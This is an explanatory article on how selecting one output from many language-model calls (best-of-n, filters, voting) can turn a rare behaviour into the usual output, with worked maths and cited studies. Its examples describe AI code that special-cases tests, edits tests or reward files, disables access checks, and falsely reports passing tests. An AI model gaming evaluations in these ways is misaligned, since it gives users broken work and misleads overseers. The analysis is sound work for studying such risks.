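# How selection across many model calls can turn a rare behaviour into the usual output

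## Many calls, one returned output: the claim and its premises

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt with more text, such as an answer, a piece of code or a plan. Many AI systems call such a model several times for a single request, compare the results and return only one. Developers do this because the best of several attempts is usually better than a single attempt. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) ran a small model of 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) eight times on each programming problem and used tests to choose among the outputs. The small model essentially matched a model of 32 billion parameters on one of four benchmarks and did better on the other three.

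The same procedure can also return outputs that nobody wants. If one call in fifty produces a certain kind of bad output, and outputs of that kind do well in the comparison, the system may return them on most requests. Someone who tests the model one call at a time will then record the behaviour as rare, even though the system's users see it often. It therefore helps to distinguish the component model, which is the language model with its weights (parameters) fixed, from the system, which is that model plus the procedure that draws outputs, scores them and returns one.

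### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes the process. The model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A decoder then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token continuations.

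A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At any setting above zero, sending the same coding prompt twice can give different programs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that sometimes only a variable name differs and sometimes the whole algorithm does.

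Some variation remains even at temperature zero, which should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces it mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the result slightly, which can lead to a different answer.

Small differences grow when the model works as an agent, running tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on a single try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every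 time. So on more than a third of the issues, some tries succeeded and others failed. An agent's other behaviour on a task can vary between runs in the same way.

### From a pool of candidates to one output

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong shipping fee on some orders, and a programmer asks an AI system to repair the code. The shop has ten automated tests, each of which runs the program on an order and compares the fee with the correct one. Three currently fail. The system sends the request to its component model many times, and each result is a candidate.

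In this invented case, 97 of every 100 candidates are partial repairs that pass eight or nine tests. One is a full repair and passes all ten. The remaining two leave the fault unfixed and add a few lines that check for the ten test orders and return the expected fees, so they also pass all ten. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

The score is the number or verdict the system acts on, here the count of tests passed. True quality is what the score should measure, here whether the shop charges real customers the right fee. A full repair and a special-cased program have the same score but very different true quality. The base rate, p, is the probability that a single candidate on this task shows the behaviour, which is 2% for special-casing. The selected share is the probability that the returned output shows the behaviour. It depends on the selector, the rule that turns the scored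 candidates into one output.

Best-of-n, the simplest such rule, draws n candidates independently, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). With n = 100 in the shop's case, at least one candidate has a perfect score about 95% of the time. Two thirds of perfect scorers are special-cased, so if the system breaks ties at random, it returns a special-cased candidate about 63% of the time. With n = 10, it does so about 18% of the time.

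The score can come from tests, but it often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that in best-of-n the reward model only reranks finished outputs and the language model needs no further training.

A filter accepts or rejects each candidate independently of the others and returns an accepted one. The shop's system could keep drawing until a candidate passes all ten tests. Special-cased programs outnumber full repairs two to one among those that pass, so the selected share of special-cased programs is 67%, however many draws it takes.

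Majority voting groups the candidates by answer and returns the most common one, without using an outside score. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as self-consistency. In an example from tingerwu's *Self-consistency* (2026), eight samples on an inequality problem gave the answer 1 four times, 2 twice and 3 twice, so the vote returned 1, although the right answer was 2. When the candidates are programs, the system can run each one on fresh orders and group those that charge the same fees. Special-cased programs still make the old mistakes on these orders and form a small group, so they seldom win. Voting generally works against rare behaviours, unless many calls share an error.

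Working systems mix these procedures. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it described a software-repair set-up that made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. The success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 77.2% with single attempts to 82.0%. CodeMonkeys, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab presented in January 2025, generates ten candidate edits for each issue, keeps the three that pass the most model-written tests, and then writes more tests to choose among them. The selector can also be a person. OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex a best-of-n option in June 2025 and invited users to compare several answers to one task and pick the best, according to the announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

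### The argument

The claim is that a system can mostly return a behaviour which its component model seldom shows. It rests on five premises:

1. On the task at hand, a single call shows the behaviour with some small probability p.
2. Candidates with the behaviour win more often than other candidates.
3. The pool is large relative to 1/p, or other candidates seldom pass.
4. The draws are independent enough on that task.
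5. Nothing after the selector removes the behaviour.

A rare behaviour can become the usual output without any component intending it. Writing about evaluation errors in general, Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is rare in the original model's outputs can become common after selection because the procedure keeps what scores well. In Wahi's calculated example with five possible outputs, the rarest has a probability of 0.5% and a true quality of 0.10 on a scale from zero to one, but a faulty score ranks it first. A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. As the pool grows, best-of-n at first raises this average to about 0.68. As the pool grows further, up to 4,096 candidates, the rare output becomes the usual selection and the average falls towards 0.10.

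The premises are matters of degree, and each can fail. First, p must be above zero, because a selector can only return something the component model has produced.

Whether candidates with the behaviour win more often depends on the particular score. Special-cased programs always pass the shop's tests, while only one in 98 of the other candidates does. A different check, such as one that searches the code for the test orders, would put special-cased programs at a disadvantage. The argument gives no reason to expect scores to favour bad behaviour in general, so each system needs its own evidence.

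Pool size matters because a rare behaviour has to appear before it can be selected. At a base rate of 2%, a pool of five contains it about 10% of the time, and a pool of 200 contains it 98% of the time. Even with a huge pool, the behaviour supplies most of the returned outputs only if it outscores nearly everything else or if few other candidates tie with it. Suppose the shop's problem were easier, and 30 candidates in 100 were full repairs. Special-cased programs would still pass the filter at more than three times the overall rate for other candidates, but they would make up only 2 of every 32 accepted programs, or about 6%. Such a behaviour is therefore most likely to supply most of the returned outputs on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom pass.

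Independence is easy to overlook because an average rate doesn't show whether it holds. A behaviour that appears in 2% of all calls might have a 2% chance of appearing on every task. It might also appear on every call for 2% of tasks and never on the others, in which case all the calls for a given task behave the same way and the selector has nothing to choose between. Real failures fall somewhere between these two cases. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 easy questions to current models, six times each, in families of four closely related questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single calls. For 92.4% of the families, it was right on all of 16 calls, four to each question. If every call had carried the same independent 2.2% risk, the 92.4% figure would have been about 70%, so the failures must cluster on certain questions. Across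 the 18 models in the main comparison, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. More calls would do little to help with such questions, and they would also do little to amplify a bad behaviour that depends wholly on the task.

The last premise is that no later check rejects the chosen output. A programmer who reads the repaired code may notice a list of ten familiar orders in it, and a second set of tests, not used in the selection, would expose the fault. If the system then discards the program and chooses again, the share of special-cased programs among its final outputs falls. A check that only records the failure does not change which program the user receives.

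### What heavy use and retraining do instead

A rare failure will also appear somewhere if people use a model often enough. At a base rate of 2%, a million single calls give about 20,000 special-cased programs, but these are still 2% of the outputs. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra likewise went wrong in at least one of the 16 calls in 7.6% of the families, without any selection for wrong answers. Selection, unlike heavy use, raises the share of outputs that are bad, so one person making one request is likely to receive the behaviour.

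Retraining changes the base rate by changing the weights, but a new prompt can also change it while the weights stay the same. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judging model approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

One can tell these effects apart by turning the selector off and looking at single outputs on the same tasks. If special-casing still appears in only 2% of single outputs but in 67% of the outputs the system returns, selection is responsible. If it is also common in single outputs, the cause is the weights, the prompt or the task.

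A prompt may make a behaviour somewhat more common, and selection may then amplify it. If developers then train the model on the selected outputs, a step known as distillation, the model can learn the behaviour and will produce it without a selector.

### The behaviours at issue

Special-casing is a form of evaluator gaming, in which a candidate earns its score without doing the task. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a study of selection at each step of an agent's work, lists other forms in coding: editing the tests, writing directly to the reward file, and copying the reference solution.

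An unsafe shortcut may fully complete the task, but by harmful or forbidden means. For example, an agent might switch off an access check because the program runs more easily without it. A deceptive output misleads its reader or evaluator, for instance by reporting that all tests passed when none ran. Calling an output deceptive does not imply that the model had anything like an intention to deceive. One candidate can fit several of these descriptions.

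Rare good solutions also belong on the list, since developers draw many candidates in the hope of finding them. The shop's filter raises the share of full repairs from 1% to 33% and the share of special-cased programs from 2% to 67%. Both shares rise by the same factor because both kinds of program always pass the tests, and the filter selects only on test results.

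## How far selection can raise the share of a behaviour

In the shop's case, a filter raised the share of special-cased programs from 2% to 67%. The size of such a rise depends on a few probabilities. A filter is the simplest selector to analyse because it accepts or rejects each candidate regardless of the others.

### A filter multiplies the odds

Suppose that a behaviour has base rate p on some task. Candidates that show it pass the filter at rate a<sub>1</sub>, and all other candidates pass at rate a<sub>0</sub>. Out of everything the component model produces, a fraction p·a<sub>1</sub> shows the behaviour and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)·a<sub>0</sub> lacks it and passes. The selected share is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

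selected share = p·a<sub>1</sub> / (p·a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)·a<sub>0</sub>)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

selected odds = p / (1 − p) × a<sub>1</sub> / a<sub>0</sub>

The last factor, a<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>0</sub>, is the pass ratio, which is the pass rate of candidates with the behaviour divided by the pass rate of those without it. The filter affects the share only through this ratio, so a strict filter and a lenient one with the same ratio give the same share.

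Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a task, and every cheat passes the filter. In 100,000 attempts there are 1,000 cheats and 99,000 honest attempts. If 5% of the honest attempts pass, the filter accepts 4,950 of them along with the 1,000 cheats, so 17% of accepted outputs are cheats. If only 0.1% of honest attempts pass, the filter accepts 99 of them, and cheats make up 91% of accepted outputs. The share is higher in the second case because fewer honest attempts pass, even though the model cheats equally often in both.

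| Honest attempts that pass | Pass ratio | Cheats among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

A behaviour supplies more than half of the accepted outputs once the pass ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 99 here.

Selection tends to amplify a cheat most on hard tasks, because difficulty makes honest attempts fail more often but doesn't affect a program that merely looks up the expected answers. Other bad behaviours may not get this advantage. An agent that switches off an access check, for example, may still have to do the rest of the job, and if the job is hard, it will usually fail like the others. If the pass rates with and without the behaviour fall in proportion, the pass ratio stays the same and difficulty doesn't change how much selection amplifies the behaviour.

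Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes a case at the opposite extreme. A program picks at random between two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs raises the better action's share from 50% to 50.5%. Russo studies training a model to imitate its own successes, but the mix of actions it learns to imitate is the same mix that a filter keeps. Russo proves that one standard measure of the change in this mix exactly equals the variance of the pass rates divided by the square of their average. This measure is 0.0001 in the two-action example and about 82 for the cheat on the hardest task in the table. A filter that rejects half of all candidates can leave the mix almost unchanged if it rejects all kinds at nearly the same rate.

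A filter can also accept many bad outputs without amplifying them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that pass a benchmark's original tests but fail a more thorough set. They report that on the harder problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, 87% of the programs written by the model Llama 3.1 8B were wrong. The original tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs and all of the correct ones. By the formula, 63% of the accepted programs on these problems are wrong. The filter has still lowered the share of wrong programs from 87%, because the pass ratio for wrong programs as a whole is only one quarter. Certain kinds of wrong program, such as those that fail only on unusual inputs the tests omit, can still become more common.

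### More draws change whether anything passes

So far the filter has had an unlimited supply of candidates. With a fixed number N, all of them may fail. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Let a be the probability that a single candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted, whether correct or not. The system returns a random accepted candidate, or nothing if there is none. The probability that it returns a correct one is

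S<sub>N</sub> = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

Picking at random among the candidates that pass is equivalent to putting all N candidates in a random order and returning the first that passes. The probability that this candidate is in position k and is correct is (1 − s)<sup>k−1</sup>·a, because the k − 1 candidates before it must all fail. Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to N gives the formula.

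The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. Only the second depends on N, so drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to return something but does not change how likely a returned candidate is to be correct.

The formula works for any behaviour if one replaces a with p·a<sub>1</sub>. For the 1% cheat on the task where honest attempts pass 0.1% of the time, it gives:

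| Candidates drawn | Returns a cheat | Returns an honest output | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% |

Cheats make up 91% of what the system returns in each row, but the number of cheats per request rises almost tenfold from the first row to the last. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives a similar rise for best-of-n with a threshold for acceptable scores. When good responses to a prompt are rare, the chance of accepting a bad one grows with the number of candidates. This is the chance that the top-scoring candidate both clears the threshold and is bad, so it can grow even when the mix of accepted outputs stays the same.

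A system that has to answer may fall back on a rejected candidate instead of returning nothing. The behaviour's share of the selected outputs then depends on the number of candidates. This is why best-of-n in the shop's case returned special-cased programs more often with 100 candidates than with 10.

Even a faulty filter can look reliable when there are few draws. Iyengar proves a limit on how far its success rate can fall below that of an ideal filter, which accepts the same correct candidates and no wrong ones. With N draws, the gap is at most N times the rate at which wrong candidates pass. If one wrong candidate in 10,000 passes, the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points with 10 draws, but it could be as much as 10 points with 1,000. A developer who tests a filter only at a small N may therefore miss a large loss at a higher N.

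The mix stays constant only within a single task. Across a whole benchmark, the share of wrong programs among accepted ones can rise with the number of attempts, as Stroebl and colleagues observed on HumanEval. Most easy problems yield an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts mainly add accepted programs for hard problems, where more of them are wrong. In the model they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is 16% with one attempt per problem and 28% with unlimited attempts, although it stays at about 4% for each easy problem and 63% for each hard one. In their experiments, the share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

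### The ceiling and the floor

The result of best-of-n depends on how all the candidates in the pool rank against one another. Two limits hold regardless of the ranking, and they apply to any rule that returns one of n independent draws, including voting and a person's free choice.

The upper limit is the chance that the behaviour is in the pool at all. Each candidate lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The selected share therefore cannot exceed

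1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Best-of-n reaches this ceiling when candidates with the behaviour always outrank the rest, because the selected output then shows the behaviour whenever at least one candidate does. For a behaviour with a base rate of 1%, the ceiling is about 10% at n = 10, 50% at n = 69 and 95% at n = 300.

The lower limit on the selected share is p<sup>n</sup>, the probability that every candidate shows the behaviour and the rule has no alternative. Best-of-n reaches this limit when candidates with the behaviour always rank below the rest. The limit is practically zero for a rare behaviour (one in 10<sup>20</sup> at a base rate of 1% and n = 10) but can be substantial for a common one. If 90% of candidates contain a certain security flaw, even a perfect selector that draws ten will return a flawed one 35% of the time.

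The lowest share to which selection can reduce a flaw is one minus the highest share to which it can raise outputs without that flaw. When the behaviour is being correct, the highest share is what researchers call coverage, the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct.

The ceiling, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, is never more than n·p, so best-of-n can raise the share of a behaviour by a factor of at most n. A behaviour that appears in one call in a million will appear in at most one answer in a thousand at n = 1,000, however highly it scores. The same limit applies to a filter that keeps drawing until something passes, with the average number of draws in place of n. In the example of the hard task, the filter needs 91 draws on average and raises the share of cheats 91-fold, from 1% to 91%.

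Most behaviours will fall short of the ceiling, because candidates without the behaviour sometimes outrank those with it. The average scores of these two groups are a poor guide to the size of the shortfall. As n grows, the shortfall comes to depend on which group reaches the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows this for correct and incorrect answers.

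### Best-of-n between the limits

The exact result for best-of-n follows from the ranking. Line up all possible outputs from the lowest score to the highest, and let F<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a single draw is output i or one ranked below it. The best of n draws is no higher than output i only if all n draws are, which has probability F<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup>. Subtracting the probability that the best draw ranks below output i leaves the probability that best-of-n returns it:

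q<sub>n</sub>(i) = F<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup> − F<sub>i−1</sub><sup>n</sup>

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this formula for any model with a finite number of outputs and no tied scores. Wahi applies it to the five-output example mentioned earlier, which has these values:

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score | F |
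|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.800 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.960 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The score is nearly right for a, b and c, which together make up 96% of single draws. It is badly wrong for d and e, which are rare. For output e, the formula becomes 1 − 0.995<sup>n</sup>, the ceiling for a base rate of 0.5%, because nothing outranks it. The results for several pool sizes are:

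| n | b | c | d | e | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 16% | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 13% | 65% | 22% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 2% | 59% | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True quality rises up to eight candidates because selection mostly replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. Beyond eight, only the score keeps improving, and with 87 candidates true quality is lower than with a single draw.

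Output e becomes the usual return only at n = 139, well after the decline has begun. Output d, a less extreme error that is seven times as common, causes most of the early damage. Its share climbs to about 65% near n = 59, then shrinks as e displaces it. A behaviour that selection has amplified can become rare again at a larger n if something rarer scores higher. This can happen to cheats when full solutions outrank them. If 1% of draws are cheats and 0.1% are full solutions, best-of-n returns a cheat 57% of the time at n = 100, about 72% at n = 239, and 37% at n = 1,000.

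Wahi also tries a second score, whose largest error is on the common output a, which it therefore ranks first. With only two candidates, the system already returns output a 75% of the time, and average true quality drops from 0.31 to 0.18. A developer would notice this fault in the smallest trial. With the first score, trials with up to eight candidates would show only improvement.

The five outputs are invented, but Iyengar derives the general limit for best-of-n. As n grows, the share of correct outputs approaches the share among the highest-scoring candidates. In the shop's case, the share of special-cased programs under best-of-n therefore approaches the share under the filter. With a finer score, the top candidates can be better or worse than the typical accepted one. Iyengar compared the two kinds of selection on published answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500,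 the answer scored highest by Weaver, a method that combines many evaluators, was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call per candidate.

### Why a small overall change can hide a large one

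Researchers often measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the system's outputs and those of single calls. For each output, they divide the probability that the system returns it by the probability that a single call produces it, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs the system returns. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if selection leaves the probability of every output unchanged.

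A post by OpenAI on the mathematics of best-of-n describes this number as a measure of how much optimisation one has done. If a system draws until it gets an output from some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Returning only the top tenth of outputs, for example, costs log 10, or 2.3 nats. Best-of-n does something similar with the top 1/n of outputs, which would cost log n, but its winner sometimes comes from a little further down. The result is slightly smaller:

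log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive this by giving each output a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n draws has rank u with density n·u<sup>n−1</sup>. The logarithm of this density, averaged over the winners, is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates.

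The derivation assumes that no two draws are identical or have the same score. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many researchers had treated as always exact, is an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, which is exactly the floor. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true divergence when each possible output is so unlikely that the same one seldom appears twice in a pool.

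Best-of-n cannot move the outputs as a whole very far from those of single calls, but it can still greatly change how often a rare behaviour appears. The divergence is an average over the outputs the system returns, so a behaviour that makes up 1% of them gets only 1% of the weight. It also uses the logarithm of each increase, so a 10,000-fold increase counts as only 9.2.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) estimates that raising an output's probability from q to α, where α is small but much larger than q, requires a KL divergence of about α·log(α/q) nats. Raising an output from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore requires only about 0.09 nats. Best-of-n can produce this change with 10,000 candidates if the score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for everything else, with ties broken at random. The general bound on the divergence for that many candidates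 is 8.2 nats. You could not tell from either the true divergence or the bound which behaviour had become 10,000 times as common.

Russo asks how common a rare action can become under a fixed divergence budget. If its base rate is δ, the highest possible share shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ). With a budget of half a nat, a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million can reach about 5%, and one with a base rate of one in a billion can still reach about 3%. Making a behaviour rarer in the component model therefore gives little protection if the divergence is the only limit. Best-of-n also has its own ceiling, which does fall in proportion to the base rate when n·δ is small.

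A divergence budget limits how many percentage points a behaviour can gain. Wahi uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to bound how far selection can change the average error of a score. Applied to a behaviour's share, the inequality limits the rise to the square root of half the divergence. At 0.09 nats, no behaviour can gain more than 21 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and so rules out nothing. The general bound on divergence for best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20.

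Developers have often found much larger divergences acceptable. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning (training a model to earn a higher score) typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. A system with that divergence could return only outputs that together make up one in 22,000 of the base model's outputs. Whether those outputs are good or bad depends on which outputs score highly.

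## When the score favours a behaviour

Selection amplifies a behaviour only if candidates that show it win more often than other candidates. The behaviour's correlation with the score can be a misleading guide to this. Candidates that show a behaviour can score worse on average than the others and still make up most of the returned outputs. A behaviour can also spread when the score doesn't depend on it. An equation from evolutionary biology shows which correlation matters.

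### The Price equation for a yes-or-no trait

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) explains it with a shopper choosing apples. A grocer has three apples with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The shopper takes the best one, so the average quality in the basket is 0.9.

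Each apple has a selection weight, which is its share of the apples after selection divided by its share before. (These weights are unrelated to the weights of a language model.) The chosen apple went from a third of the apples to all of them, so its weight is 3, and the other two have a weight of 0. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance of weight and quality is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the rise in average quality.

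The same calculation works for a yes-or-no trait. Let z be 1 for a candidate that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of z is the behaviour's share. Let w be the candidate's selection weight. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives a form of the equation that divides by the average weight, w̄, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter:

change in share = Cov(w, z) / w̄

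To see why this holds, note that selection multiplies the probability of each output by w/w̄. The selected share is therefore the average of w·z, divided by w̄. Subtracting the base rate, which is the average of z, leaves the covariance divided by w̄. If candidates with the behaviour have an average weight of w<sub>1</sub> and the others w<sub>0</sub>, the equation becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>) / w̄

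For a filter, the weight is the probability of passing. The earlier cheat has a base rate of 1% and always passes, while honest attempts pass 0.1% of the time. The cheat's share rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.999 / 0.011, or 90 percentage points, from 1% to 91% as before.

Price's full equation has a second term for changes in the trait itself, such as bruises from handling the apples. That term is zero when a selector returns its chosen output unaltered, but it is needed when a system rewrites that output. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* points out that the equation is only bookkeeping. It holds for every selector, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone works out the weights.

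The quantity z can also be something else, such as true quality. If z is the selection weight itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses this to derive a version of Fisher's theorem, in which selection without mutation never lowers average fitness. Selection can still lower average true quality, because the covariance between true quality and the selection weight can be negative.

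### Why the average score is a poor guide

In best-of-n, a candidate that scores higher than a fraction u of single draws has a weight of n·u<sup>n−1</sup>, and the average weight is 1. With 100 candidates, an output at the 99th percentile of scores has a weight of 37. At the 95th percentile the weight is 0.6, and at the 90th it is 0.003. Nearly all the covariance therefore comes from the top few percent of scores. A behaviour's correlation with the score depends instead on the average scores with and without the behaviour, and most of the outputs in those averages are below that range.

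Suppose that scores without a certain behaviour follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the behaviour, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 2, and the base rate is 1%. A risky strategy might have scores like these if it usually fails but occasionally does extremely well. The correlation between the behaviour and the score is about −0.1, and a candidate with the behaviour beats one without it only a third of the time. At high scores, however, the wider spread matters more than the lower mean:

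| Score above | Candidates without the behaviour | Candidates with it | Behaviour's share above this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.13% | 98% |

The second and third columns give the fraction of each group that scores above the cut-off. About two thirds of the candidates that score above 4 show the behaviour. If both groups had the same standard deviation, raising the cut-off would instead reduce the lower-mean group's share of the candidates above it.

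Best-of-n needs a large pool to reach such scores:

| n | Selected share of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 54% |

With two to seven candidates, selection makes the behaviour rarer than in single calls, so a developer who tried only small pools would conclude that the score disfavours the behaviour. The amplification is also far below the previous section's ceiling of 63% at n = 100 for this base rate.

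In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a general version of this result for systems that use two scores. Such a system discards the outputs that a safety model rejects, then returns the remaining output that a reward model scores highest. The safety model wrongly accepts some unsafe outputs, and the probability that the system returns one of them approaches 1 as the pool grows if a certain kind of cut-off exists for the reward score. The cut-off can rise with the pool size, but the expected number of accepted safe outputs above it must shrink to zero while the expected number of accepted unsafe ones grows without limit. The two normal distributions above meet this condition. In the simplest case, some unsafe outputs pass the safety model and outscore every safe output that passes, so the system returns an unsafe output whenever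 one of these is in the pool.

The average errors of the two models are a poor measure of this danger. Wachi and colleagues construct an example in which both models are wrong about a single output and right about everything else. If that output appears once in 10,000 draws, each model's root-mean-square error is a hundredth of its error on that output. Yet when the system chooses among about 30,000 candidates, it returns that output 95% of the time.

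### Precision at the top of the score range

Precision, the fraction of selected candidates that are correct, gives another way to describe the difference between a filter and best-of-n. A filter with a fixed threshold returns a random accepted candidate, so its precision is an average over everything it accepts. Iyengar shows that the precision of best-of-n depends instead on how often candidates with exactly the winner's score are correct.

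If the highest score in the pool is y, the candidate with that score is as likely to be correct as any candidate that scores y, because the other draws are independent of it. This probability is the local precision at y. The highest score varies from pool to pool, so the system's precision is the average of the local precision over the possible winning scores. As n grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so the system's precision approaches that of the highest-scoring candidates, provided that the local precision settles to a limit. If the local precision kept fluctuating as scores rose, the system's precision might have no limit either.

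The same reasoning applies to the share of a behaviour. In the example with two normal distributions, 40% of candidates scoring exactly 4 show the behaviour, but 66% of those scoring above 4 do, so a filter that accepts scores above 4 returns the behaviour 66% of the time when it returns anything. In best-of-n with 10,000 candidates, the typical winning score is about 4.1, and the winner shows the behaviour 54% of the time. This share approaches 100% as the pool grows, because winning scores rise and the share among candidates at a given score approaches 100% as that score increases.

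A filter can approach the same limit as best-of-n if its threshold rises with the computing budget. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a single question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the model's accuracy on single calls and the score's ROC curve. This curve shows what fraction of correct answers and what fraction of wrong answers pass at each threshold. If it starts smoothly from zero, both methods approach the same accuracy as the budget grows. The odds rule for filters gives this limit when applied with the pass ratio for correct answers at the strictest thresholds.

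Those thresholds have little effect on results with small pools, where the winner often has only a moderately good score. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, knowing a filter's accuracy at all budgets up to some point doesn't rule out any final accuracy from 0 to 100%. On a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they also found two scores that gave almost the same accuracy at small budgets but clearly different accuracy at large ones.

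The normal distributions in the example above illustrate the mechanism but would be a poor basis for predicting a particular system. Iyengar forecast best-of-n results for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast was 5 percentage points too high when it used the measured distribution of scores, and 7 points too low when Iyengar replaced the measured upper tails with those of a normal distribution.

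The relevant correlation is also the one within a single task, because candidates for different tasks never compete. In the same SWE-bench data, issues that the agent solved more often had higher average scores. A random correct repair outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time across all issues together, but 75% of the time among repairs of the same issue. A behaviour that is common on easy tasks could seem to help candidates win when it only occurs more often on tasks where all candidates score well.

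### The winner's curse

Even an unbiased score exaggerates the winner's quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which ten people bid for an item that is worth the same to all of them, and one of them knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

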